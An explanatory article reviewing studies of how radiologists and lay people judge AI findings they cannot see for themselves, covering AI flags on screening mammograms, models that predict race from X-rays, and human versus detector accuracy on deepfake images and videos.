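# How well non-experts can evaluate and contest AI detections that people cannot perceive

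## What it means for a machine to detect what people cannot perceive

An *imperceptible detection* is a machine finding that the person judging it cannot reliably perceive. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now marks possible tumours on breast X-rays that look normal to the radiologist, labels voice recordings synthetic, and matches blurred faces to names. Doctors, judges, jurors and the people affected by these findings have to decide whether to believe them, and examining the image or recording more closely may not settle the question.

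In 2019 a 63-year-old woman had a routine breast screening in Bergen, Norway, and was not diagnosed with cancer. In 2021 doctors found a 15-millimetre ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not left the milk ducts, in her right breast. For *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara, a commercial AI system, on the 2019 images. It gave the examination a score of 10, the highest possible, and drew a square around the place where doctors later found the tumour. Three experienced radiologists reviewed the same images without seeing the software's marks. Although they knew where the biopsy had found the cancer, they saw nothing there that would have justified calling the woman back.

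The software may have detected this woman's cancer two years early, but its mark appeared in only one of the two standard views of the breast, and a tumour that doctors diagnosed in 2021 may not have existed in 2019. The software also did poorly on similar cases. The review covered 46 interval cancers, which are cancers found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The radiologists classed 19 of them as true negatives, meaning that nothing at the site warranted a recall. Twelve of the 19 had scored too low to carry any mark. Of the other seven, only this woman's had its main mark in the right place, and a radiologist looking at the seven in 2019 could not have picked hers out by eye.

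### Scores, thresholds and errors

A *detection* is a machine's report that something is present, such as a tumour, an edit or a match. It is usually based on a *score*, a number for how closely the input resembles the cases the machine learned to flag, and a *threshold*, the score above which the machine or its users treat the case as flagged.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Swiss screening programme "donna" uses an AI system called ProFound AI. The system gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a case score from 0 to 100 for the confidence that a cancer is present now. A separate risk score estimates the chance of a diagnosis within the next two years, which is a forecast rather than a detection. The programme sends every mammogram with a case score above 55 to a consensus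 conference, the human review that other programmes call *arbitration*. It chose 55 from local data so that at most 15% of all cases would reach the conference. The threshold therefore reflects how many cases the radiologists can discuss, and scores of 54 and 56 differ mainly in whether they trigger this review.

Judging whether a detection is right or wrong requires a *ground truth*, an independent fact to compare it with. The Swiss study used an entry in the cancer registry within 24 months of a normal screen. Such an entry is solid evidence that the woman had cancer when she was diagnosed, but weaker evidence about what the earlier image contained.

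*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold. In the Swiss data, a cut-off of 25 flagged 46.2% of the interval cancers, 50 flagged 25.2% and 75 flagged 13.4%. These figures are low, but the group was unusually hard, since screening had already missed all of these cancers. In the manufacturer's reference group of women without breast cancer, 13.4% scored 50 or more, which implies a specificity of 86.6% at that cut-off. A flagged woman's chance of having cancer is a different number, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged cases that are true. A likelihood ratio helps to calculate it.

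The person who receives the output can make two kinds of error. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output, such as sending a healthy woman for a biopsy because her score was high. *Under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one. If the tumour had already been there in 2019 and a radiologist in Bergen had dismissed the square, that would have been under-reliance, even though it would also have been an entirely reasonable reading of the picture.

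### Overlooked, hidden and invisible signals

How much a person can do about either error depends on why they did not perceive the signal to begin with. There are three situations:

1. The signal is *overlooked*. A competent viewer missed it or dismissed it, and can see it once someone points it out.
2. The signal is *hidden*. The viewer can see it only after processing, such as a change of contrast or a plot of measurements taken from the image.
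3. The signal is *invisible*. The viewer sees nothing even when told where to look.

Subelack and colleagues tried to distinguish cancers that radiologists had missed from those that were not visible on the screening images. Among 151,233 women who took part in the Swiss programme from 2010 to 2019, they identified 268 interval cancers. The AI system could read the screening images for 119 of these. Older machines had produced most of the rest in a format it could not use. Three radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, reread the 119 cases mixed with 90 normal ones and discussed the suspicious cases together. They judged that 37 of the 119 (31.1%) should have led to further tests, and called these potentially missed. They found no abnormality in the other 82 (68.9%), even in retrospect.

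The 37 cases are examples of the overlooked signal, though "overlooked" often meant "noticed and then cleared". The programme's conference discussed 23 of them at the time, and 15 of the women had further investigations, some including biopsies, which found no cancer.

The 68.9% is best read as an upper limit on the share of invisible cases. The radiologists were not told where the cancer was, and someone who knew the spot might have found a trace in some of the 82 images. In about half of the 82, at least one radiologist had given a rating of 3 or higher on the five-point scale before the group settled on "no abnormality".

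The software did much better on the cancers that people could also see. Its average score was 54.1 for the potentially missed group and 23.1 for the group without visible abnormalities, and the shares scoring 50 or more were 51.4% and 13.4%. In the manufacturer's reference group, 13.4% of women without cancer also scored 50 or more, so at that cut-off the system flagged cancers with no visible sign about as often as it flagged healthy breasts. This removes most of the support for Subelack and colleagues' claim that the system adds something where radiologists see nothing. The score may still have been informative, because the reference figures do not come from the Swiss programme and another cut-off might separate the groups better. The study also could not check whether the software's marks fell on the site of the later tumour.

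*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) compared the marks made by Transpara, an AI detection program, with the sites of later cancers. Four breast radiologists in Norway examined 120 interval cancers that had received Transpara's top score, using the software's marks and the later diagnostic images. The marks matched the site of the later cancer in 93 cases. In 24 of those 93, the reviewers found no visible feature in the screening image, even with this help.

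Those 24 cases are the closest this literature comes to a count of correct detections of invisible cancers. They make up only a fifth of the cancers reviewed, and some may have been correct by chance, because 67 of the 93 marks matched the tumour in only one of the two views. Another 13 cases had a visible feature that the reviewers still considered negative. A viewer can see something and have no reason to act on it, so overlooked and invisible cancers are harder to separate than the definitions imply.

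### Recorded race in X-rays

The best-known invisible signal indicates a patient's race rather than a disease. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and maintained this performance on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They scored 0.81 on mammograms.

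The team then tried to find out what the models were using, and largely failed. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, left the models' AUC at about 0.95. The models still worked on images filtered until the team's radiologists could not tell that they were X-rays. In most cases the models did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. Heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that most influence a model's output, picked out no consistent region, so they did not give radiologists a place to look, as a mark on a mammogram does.

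There is less evidence that radiologists cannot identify a patient's self-reported race from medical images than that models can. Gichoya and colleagues refer to a widely held but tacit belief in the profession that radiologists cannot. The *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* states flatly that radiologists perform at chance level on the task. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, say more cautiously that radiologists have neither the training nor a proven ability to do it.

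Burns and colleagues also made part of the signal visible. They discarded the structure of each chest X-ray and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.77 from these counts alone. When they plotted the average counts by race, images of Black patients had more pixels in a dark range and fewer in a bright range that partly corresponds to bone. Anyone can see this difference on the chart, though nobody would see it in the X-ray. However, because the chart compares averages over many patients, a radiologist cannot use it to confirm a prediction about one person.

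Later researchers have proposed more explanations but have not agreed on one. According to *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), models that predicted race from heart scans responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. The year of the scan also mattered, possibly because staff changed how they took the images. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the signal in chest X-rays to how hospitals acquire the images, not to anatomy. They used an automated system that describes differences between sets of images, and its top-ranked answer was right in only 47% of the test comparisons that radiologists had validated. When Burns and colleagues used data from only one scanner model, with fixed tube voltage and exposure, their full-image model still scored 0.99. The most plausible reading is that several weak traces, some from bodies and some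 from equipment and procedure, add up to a strong prediction, though none of these studies fully explains it.

The finding was alarming because of what it could mean for diagnosis. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the 2022 study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) warned that a diagnostic model could use race to misclassify Black patients and that a radiologist with the same images would not notice. But a model able to learn race need not use it, as Sutariya and Petersen (2026) stress in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They measured how much racial information a model trained only to diagnose disease contained and got AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.86 in a similar test in the preprint. The tests differed in data and preparation, so the drop has no single cause. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered this AUC on outside data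 from 0.623 to 0.593 and left diagnostic performance almost unchanged. The danger looks more manageable than it did in 2021, but a radiologist watching the model's output would still not notice if it used race to misclassify patients.

Race is one of several characteristics that models can detect in images. Models can also predict age, sex, smoking status and systolic blood pressure from photographs of the retina, according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021).

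### When a radiologist is a non-expert

A *non-expert decision-maker* is someone who must act on a detection without being able to assess the signal or the system behind it. Like a juror, an experienced breast radiologist can be in this position, even one with 28 years of screening experience, as one of the Bergen reviewers had. If she has only overlooked a signal, she can use her training to assess it once someone points to the spot. But she was trained to link visible patterns to disease, and that training doesn't help her assess a signal she cannot see. She will truthfully report seeing nothing whether the machine is right or wrong. She still knows more than a juror about which tumours mammograms tend to miss and which further test might find them.

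A non-expert can still examine the explanation that comes with the output, which may be *local* (about this image) or *global* (about how the system decides in general). A mark or heatmap is a local explanation. It can be enough for a tumour that was overlooked but is visible, because the viewer can look at the marked area and verify the detection. When the tumour is invisible to people, the mark shows where the model responded but not whether the response was correct.

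Another source of evidence is the system's record on cases where the truth later became known. How closely those cases match the one at hand matters a great deal. Among interval cancers classed as true negatives, Transpara's marks were in the right place in 37 of 56 in the study by Koch and colleagues, but in one of seven in the review by Moshina and colleagues. The gap shows that a success rate from one setting is a poor guide to the next, although the second figure rests on very few cases. It does not show that the product got worse, because the two studies used different versions of the software on different kinds of mammogram, and only Koch's reviewers could see the marks when they classed a cancer as a true negative.

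The last resource is independent evidence, which bears on the same question without passing through the same model. Moshina and colleagues used ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging, among other methods, to locate tumours that the screening mammograms did not show. For a disputed recording, the evidence might be the original file or a witness to the conversation. For recorded race, one can ask the patient. In screening, this evidence is hard to obtain because someone must order the extra test based on a score and an apparently normal image. At the Swiss threshold of 55, the software would have flagged nine of the 82 cancers in which the reviewers saw no abnormality. Subelack and colleagues list the conference's handling of such cases as a question for further research, and a study of arbitration in Britain's National Health Service bears on it directly.

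## What radiologists do when only the AI flags a cancer

Radiologists dismiss most of the mammograms that only the software flagged. They are usually right, because most of these women are healthy, but the dismissed cases include many of the cancers that the software might have helped find earlier. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* by asking readers to arbitrate old mammograms from women whose later health was already known.

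### The NHS arbitration study

In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), two trained readers, mostly radiologists but also some radiographers, examine each screening mammogram. Some centres send a case to arbitration only when the two readers disagree, and others do so whenever either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. Warren's team, which included staff of Google, the software's maker, selected 50,000 women from two London centres, one with each policy. They excluded women whose cases the software could not process, such as those with implants, and a few with unclear records, which left 45,602.

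The records covered 39 months after each screen, long enough to include the next routine screen three years later. In that time, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. The original screen found 352 of these cancers, 136 were interval cancers, and the next screen found the other 235, called *next-round cancers*.

The team compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. The human arm used two readers' original recall decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the software's. Wherever a centre's policy called for arbitration, two of the study's 22 readers decided the case afresh, 8,732 times in all. The readers had 3 to 36 years of experience, but only one had worked with AI before. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, and in the AI arm they then saw the software's boxes and the first reader's opinion. They did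 not see the software's scores, so they could not tell a box that barely passed the threshold from one that passed it easily.

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the screen | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
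| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the figures before arbitration, a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her. In the AI arm, the two readers are the software and the first human reader. On its own, the software flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers.

Overall sensitivity was similar in the two arms, at 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. Both figures are low only because the count includes cancers that were found up to three years later. The AI arm needed 46% fewer initial readings than the human arm but 53% more arbitrations.

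The table also implies that, before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers and the human arm had flagged 51. After arbitration, 31 and 21 were still flagged, so the AI arm's lead had shrunk from 73 cancers to ten.

Arbitrating readers also dismissed many early signs that only people had reported. They dismissed 59% of the flagged interval and next-round cancers in the human arm, compared with 75% in the AI arm. Arbitration is meant to clear healthy women, who made up 8,148 of the 8,732 cases, and some faint cancers will be missed in the process. The higher rate in the AI arm could mean that readers distrusted the software or that the cancers it flagged were harder to see, but these totals cannot separate the two explanations.

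### When overruling was reasonable

In the AI arm, the readers overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer: 13 with cancers that the original screen had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. They also overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. They recalled the other 817, some of whom the first human reader may have flagged too.

These numbers strongly support the readers' decisions. Of the 2,400 women for whom they overruled the software, 3.9% had cancer within 39 months, compared with 20% of the women they recalled in the AI arm. Recalling all 2,400 as well would have more than doubled the number of women called back and lowered specificity from 96.8% to about 92%.

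When readers dismissed an AI flag, the woman still had a higher than average risk of cancer. Leaving aside the 13 cancers found at the original screen, about 3.4% of these women had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women in the study. A fourfold increase in a small risk may not justify an immediate recall, but it could justify another scan in less than three years. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up and additional imaging as possible uses of the software, but the readers in their study could only recall a woman or send her back to routine screening.

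Whether a particular dismissal was a mistake depends on what the software had shown the readers. The team knew the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 women:

- In 24, the software marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it marked the cancer and other places as well.
- In 4, the woman had two cancers and it marked one of them.
- In 36, it marked the wrong place.

The 36 misplaced marks are poor examples of under-reliance. The readers checked the spots the software marked and correctly found no cancer there. A tumour later found elsewhere in the same woman doesn't make the mark better evidence.

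Warren and colleagues suspect that extra marks from the software also contributed to the dismissals. Women whose cancers were flagged by the software but dismissed by readers had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.12 for healthy women. A reader who recognises that one box marks a harmless calcium deposit has some reason to doubt the box beside it. More than half of the readers who answered a survey after the study said the software flagged calcium deposits too readily.

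The 24 women with a correct mark and no false ones are the most likely cases of under-reliance, but the readers may have judged well on what they could see. The Norwegian study by Koch and colleagues showed that a correct mark does not always make a tumour visible. Some of the cancers found at the next round may also not have existed at the original screen, so the marks for those would have been correct only by chance.

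The original screen had found 13 of the cancers. NHS staff had recalled and diagnosed these women, so the images probably contained something that a reader could act on. But pairs in the human arm, working without AI, also rejected 26 of the 352 cancers of this kind, so some of the 13 dismissals are probably ordinary disagreement between experts.

### Whether a recall for the wrong place is a detection

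In Warren's main sensitivity figures, a flag counts as correct if the woman had cancer, wherever the mark was. When the team required the mark to match the tumour, the software's own sensitivity fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers. By this stricter count, nearly half of the early detections that arbitration could have preserved did not mark the tumour.

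Many of the misplaced marks were at least on the correct breast. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same software on 115,973 women at five NHS services. When the software flagged an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases and the tumour in 58.1%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%.

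The software's design may be one reason. One part assesses all four images together, another draws boxes around suspicious areas, and a third combines their results to score each box. A box's score therefore depends partly on the rest of the examination. Something suspicious elsewhere in the breast could raise the score of a box around harmless tissue, though neither study tested whether this happens.

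The value to the woman of a recall for the wrong place depends on the tests that follow. An MRI scan of both breasts might find a tumour that the software had not marked, but an ultrasound of the marked area alone would probably miss it and might falsely reassure her. Further tests had cleared some of the Swiss women who later developed interval cancers. Such a recall is best treated as a warning about the woman's risk rather than a detection, because a doctor would still have to find the tumour.

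### Three live screening programmes

Warren's readers knew that their decisions would not affect a patient. Three other studies followed AI flags in working programmes, where a recall led to real tests.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the GEMINI study, in which software ran in the background while a Scottish service read the mammograms of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen in the usual way. If the normal process cleared a woman whom the software had flagged, two or three senior readers looked at her mammograms again with the software's marks visible. They were instructed to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. They reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. Human readers had already sent four of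 those 11 women to arbitration, which had cleared them, so the software was not alone in flagging those four.

A German screening unit used the AI software Transpara as a third reader for 15,356 women. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that every examination with the top score of 10 went to the consensus conference, even when both radiologists had passed it. Adding the software raised the number of cases at the conference from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838 and cancers found from 105 to 115.

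The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was much larger and placed the software earlier in the process. Its 119 radiologists, at 12 German sites, could choose case by case whether to use an AI-supported viewer. They first read the mammogram without help. If a radiologist judged it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

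| | Cases reviewed because of an AI flag | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 | 20 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 7 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2,233 | 541 (24%) | 204 | 38 |

The German and Scottish systems used very different thresholds and raised alerts at different stages of screening, so the table doesn't show that German radiologists trust AI more. The software in Aberdeen sent 12.4% of all women for extra review, while the PRAIM alert was set to fire for about 1.5%, so each PRAIM alert was stronger evidence of cancer. The Scottish panel saw only women whom the entire normal process had cleared. A PRAIM alert reached one radiologist, and the second reader might have flagged the same woman anyway, so Eisemann's claim that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204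 cancers is probably too strong.

PRAIM's 48% acceptance rate has another weakness as a measure of trust. Some radiologists used the AI-supported viewer for examinations that the software had already tagged as normal and read the rest in their ordinary viewer, which could not show alerts. They did this partly because the AI viewer lacked some features, such as enlarging all four images at once. The team adjusted its comparison of cancer detection rates for this habit, but the acceptance rate still comes only from cases that radiologists read in the AI viewer.

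The extra cancers also varied in how much an early diagnosis was likely to matter. In Lehnen's study, only the software flagged ten cancers. Nine were invasive, all of a hormone-sensitive, slowly dividing type, and the tenth was a ductal carcinoma in situ. In Aberdeen, seven of the 11 were invasive, and three of the four in situ cancers were high-grade. In PRAIM, 61 of the 204 were in situ. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, so a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag does not always harm the woman.

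None of the three studies yet shows how many of the women whose flags readers dismissed had cancer. De Vries and colleagues did not have three years of follow-up, and Lehnen and colleagues classed a woman as negative if the conference recommended no further tests. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the 1,156 rejected alerts could reflect sound decisions or missed cancers. If Warren's rate of 3.4% applied in Aberdeen, about 40 of the 1,290 women whom the panel did not recall would be diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round. This is a rough estimate because the software and threshold were different.

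*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, an earlier study of the same additional-reader design, gives similar results. The title suggests that the AI was in live use. The study reports 70 extra recalls and 24 extra cancers. Like the others, it shows what readers gained from the flags they accepted.

### Earlier mammograms and the reasons for dismissal

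The Scottish panel recorded why it dismissed each flag. In 53.6% of the dismissals, the readers compared the image with an earlier mammogram and saw no notable change. In 30.2%, the marked area had benign features, and in 7.0% it showed calcium in a blood vessel. Old surgical scars or areas that doctors had already investigated accounted for 4.2%. The readers gave "no lesions seen" for only 2.4%, or about 31 women.

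A radiologist who rejects an AI flag has usually seen something at the marked spot and decided it is harmless, so much of the disagreement is over what a visible feature means. Signals she cannot see seem to be a small part of her daily work, although they may account for a larger share of the cancers she misses.

The panel spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the 1,345 cases and recalled seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. When it spent between one and two minutes, it recalled 17%. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers could assess the software critically and overrule it easily. That is plausible when the flag marks a scar or a calcified artery. But about 96% of the flags ended in no recall, so the panel may also have dismissed them quickly because it had stopped expecting them to be right.

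Earlier mammograms give readers a good reason to disagree with software that does not use them. A lump that has looked the same for three years is less worrying than a new one, but a program that uses only the current images cannot tell them apart. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier screening images, the software flagged 7.1% and the first human reader flagged 11.8%, and both found a similar number of cancers. Among women who had attended before, the software flagged more than the human readers did.

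Comparison with earlier mammograms can also mislead. Three quarters of the 93 women in Warren's study whose cancers the readers overruled had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. The readers said the earlier images had changed their decision for 65.7% of the women in the first group who had them (the paper's discussion gives 71%). The comparison therefore helped persuade two experts not to recall about 46 women who had cancer or were about to develop it. This does not prove that the comparison was a bad guide, because the readers said it had changed their decision about as often, 60.0% of the time, across all the AI-arm cases with earlier images.

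The PRAIM system combined scores from current and earlier mammograms when earlier ones were available, which removes one standard reason for radiologists to reject an alert. This may have contributed to its higher acceptance rate, but the stricter threshold alone could explain the difference.

### Whether it matters that the flag came from an AI

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, a woman's case went to a consensus discussion if either of two radiologists or the software flagged it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that these discussions led to recalls for 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the software. Among the women recalled, however, cancer was found in 22% of those flagged only by the software and 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist. For invasive cancer alone, Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated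 Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports rates of 13% and 3.07%, respectively.

These figures suggest that radiologists demanded more evidence before acting on the software's flags than on a colleague's. The higher yield doesn't prove that they demanded too much, because recalling only the most convincing cases raises the share with cancer even when few cancers remain among the dismissed cases. Cancers found per flag are a better comparison, and the software still did better, with about ten per 1,000 AI-only flags compared with five per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist. The investigators had not yet analysed the trial's interval cancers, which are needed to tell whether the consensus groups wrongly dismissed more cancers when the flag came from the software.

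The trial also cannot separate the effect of a flag's source from that of its content, because software and radiologists flag different things. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for mammograms from 220 women, in whom there were 95 cancers. The first reader was the software in half of the cases and one of five radiologists in the other half. The first reader's marks looked the same either way, but in a random half of the cases the second readers were told whether a person or the software had made them. They could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own, and their decision was final.

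Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether a radiologist or the software had made the marks, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. The paper's abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was an AI, but its results section refers to learning the first reader's identity, human or AI. In a separate analysis of first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the software had read first. Most of that advantage came from removing the software's false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower with the software first (80.8%) than with a radiologist first (85.0%), because the software raised more false alarms to begin with.

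The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks, mostly on small lumps or subtle differences between the breasts. All 13 were made by the software and none by radiologists, but the readers knew the source in only seven cases. An aversion to AI should have produced more dismissals when they knew. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect with so few cases, but the near-even split suggests that the readers were reacting to the marks themselves. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the boxes may have fitted the tumours badly or that false alarms elsewhere may have distracted the readers.

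Their data also offer some support for dismissing a mark when nothing is visible. Two radiologists later examined all 420 areas that the software had marked. In 23 of them they saw only normal breast tissue, and all 23 were false alarms. But screening had detected the cancers in this study, so few if any were invisible tumours that the software might have marked correctly. The readers also had no earlier mammograms, and they may have been more alert than in routine work because well over a third of the women had cancer.

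AI can also lead radiologists to dismiss something they have noticed, by not flagging it. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had breast radiologists in Sweden read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and again at least six weeks later with it. With AI, specificity rose from 67% to 86% and sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. First-reader assessments changed from positive to negative 66 times and from negative to positive twice. Second-reader assessments changed from positive to negative 102 times and from negative to positive four times.

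Of the 168 suspicions that the radiologists dropped because the AI had not flagged them, 57 were correct. They most often dropped suspicions based on faint signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, and seldom dropped findings they had rated as probably or definitely malignant. They added only six suspicions because of an AI flag. That is far fewer than they dropped, even allowing for the fact that half of the women had cancer, which led the radiologists to flag far more than they would in normal screening and left them many more suspicions to drop than to add.

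## How people and deepfake detectors judge the same images, voices and videos

A *deepfake* is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI and presented as real. Deepfakes allow cleaner experiments than mammograms, because researchers who produce the fakes know for certain which files are fake. Even so, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review of 40 studies, reports that people beat AI models in some studies and lost in others. Much of this disagreement seems to come from which files and detectors the researchers chose.

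### How a detector scores a file

Developers train a detector on files labelled real or fake, and it learns features that separate the two. To score a video, many detectors find the face in each sampled frame, crop it and give the frame a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly fake. They then combine the frame scores into one score for the video. The threshold for calling the video fake is often 0.5.

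A detector can use traces that viewers do not notice. Image generators often leave a faint statistical pattern, or "fingerprint", in the picture. Some detectors look for it with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into coarse and fine repeating patterns and measures the strength of each. Others check whether the lips match the speech or, in high-quality footage, whether the skin changes colour slightly with the pulse. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) found that detectors' accuracy varied with a video's colour balance in both sets of videos tested, while people's accuracy did not.

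Such traces are fragile. Compression, which phones and websites use to make files smaller, can blur them or leave similar marks on genuine footage.

### Still images and videos

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested University of Florida students and detectors on the same files. In the first of two studies, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces. Half were photographs from Flickr, and half were images generated by NVIDIA's StyleGAN2. The students were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. They recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the fakes. One detector, a neural network, was right 97% of the time on both kinds. Another, which analysed frequency patterns, was right 79% of the time.

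The team had excluded fakes with visible flaws, which removed clues the students could have used but probably left the fingerprint intact. That choice is reasonable, since a careful forger would do the same, but it means the 49% applies to well-made fakes. Students with better analytical thinking or internet skills did no better than the rest, as one would expect if the fakes had almost no visible clues.

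The second study used 70 ten-second clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a large public collection of real and altered videos. The 1,901 students who took part were right 63% of the time, recognising 75% of the real clips and 50% of the fakes. The better of two detectors was right 49% of the time. It flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the real clips, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart.

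Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that movement and timing give people clues that detectors use poorly. They may be right, but the detectors dated from 2018 and 2019, and the team excluded any trained on DFDC videos. This fairly tested how well existing detectors work on unfamiliar material. It can't support the general claim in the headline of the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* that people outperform AI on deepfake videos.

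Postiglione and colleagues at Northwestern University tested far more detectors. Early in 2025, a US judge had asked them for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, and the detectors they tried failed to recognise the fakes. The camera moved a lot, and the judge's face was often small or partly hidden. The team suspected that such ordinary footage was harder for detectors than the videos in standard tests.

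One study compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. The first set, DF40, is a standard benchmark of YouTube footage in which most people face the camera. For the second, CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home, drinking coffee or moving around a room, and the researchers swapped faces using publicly available software. On DF40, people averaged 74.3% accuracy and detectors 61.0%. On the home videos, people averaged 78.4% and detectors 53.7%.

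The detector figures are averages over 95 detectors built from 32 designs, nearly all of which the team trained on three public datasets in turn. A newsroom or a court expert would choose a better detector than the average. On DF40 the detectors differed widely, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the best probably matched or beat the average person. On the home videos the standard deviation was only 4 points, so choosing a better detector would have gained little.

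Picture quality may not be the only reason for the wider gap on home videos. The fakes in the two sets were also made with different software, and a third of the detectors had been trained on other videos from DF40, while none had been trained on CharadesDF. People did slightly better on the home videos, so those fakes may have been easier for them to spot.

### Why the video studies disagree

Other researchers have found that detectors judge videos much more accurately than people do. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results for 40 clips from FakeAVCeleb, a collection in which the picture, the sound or both may be fake. Detectors judged 87.5% to 97.5% of these clips correctly, while people judged 63.3% correctly.

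| Material | People | Detectors | Which detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 49% | 97% and 79% | Two existing image detectors |
| DFDC videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 63% | 49% and 39% | Two from 2018–19, not trained on DFDC |
| FakeAVCeleb videos (Hashmi and colleagues) | 63% | 87.5% to 97.5% | Detectors from earlier research |
| DF40 videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 74% | 61% | Average of 95, a third trained on DF40 |
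| CharadesDF home videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 78% | 54% | Average of the same 95, none trained on CharadesDF |

On video, people's accuracy stays between 63% and 78%, while detectors range from 39% to 97.5%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the detectors, probably mainly because of what they were trained on. The clearest example is DFDC. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) used the detector that had won the challenge DFDC was made for. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the study's data, that detector was right on 78% of 54 DFDC videos. The Florida team's detectors, which had never trained on such videos, did no better than chance. The comparison is rough because the clips were different, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points or more.

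Recording quality matters too, though neither the Florida nor the Northwestern team varied compression separately. Many of the 95 detectors were trained on material from the same two collections as DF40's real videos, so they had learned from footage with similar processing. The home videos were darker and blurrier, and on average the software found a face in only about 81% of the frames. Postiglione and colleagues suspect that detectors mistake ordinary compression marks for signs of forgery, which would explain why detectors in both studies tended to call real videos fake.

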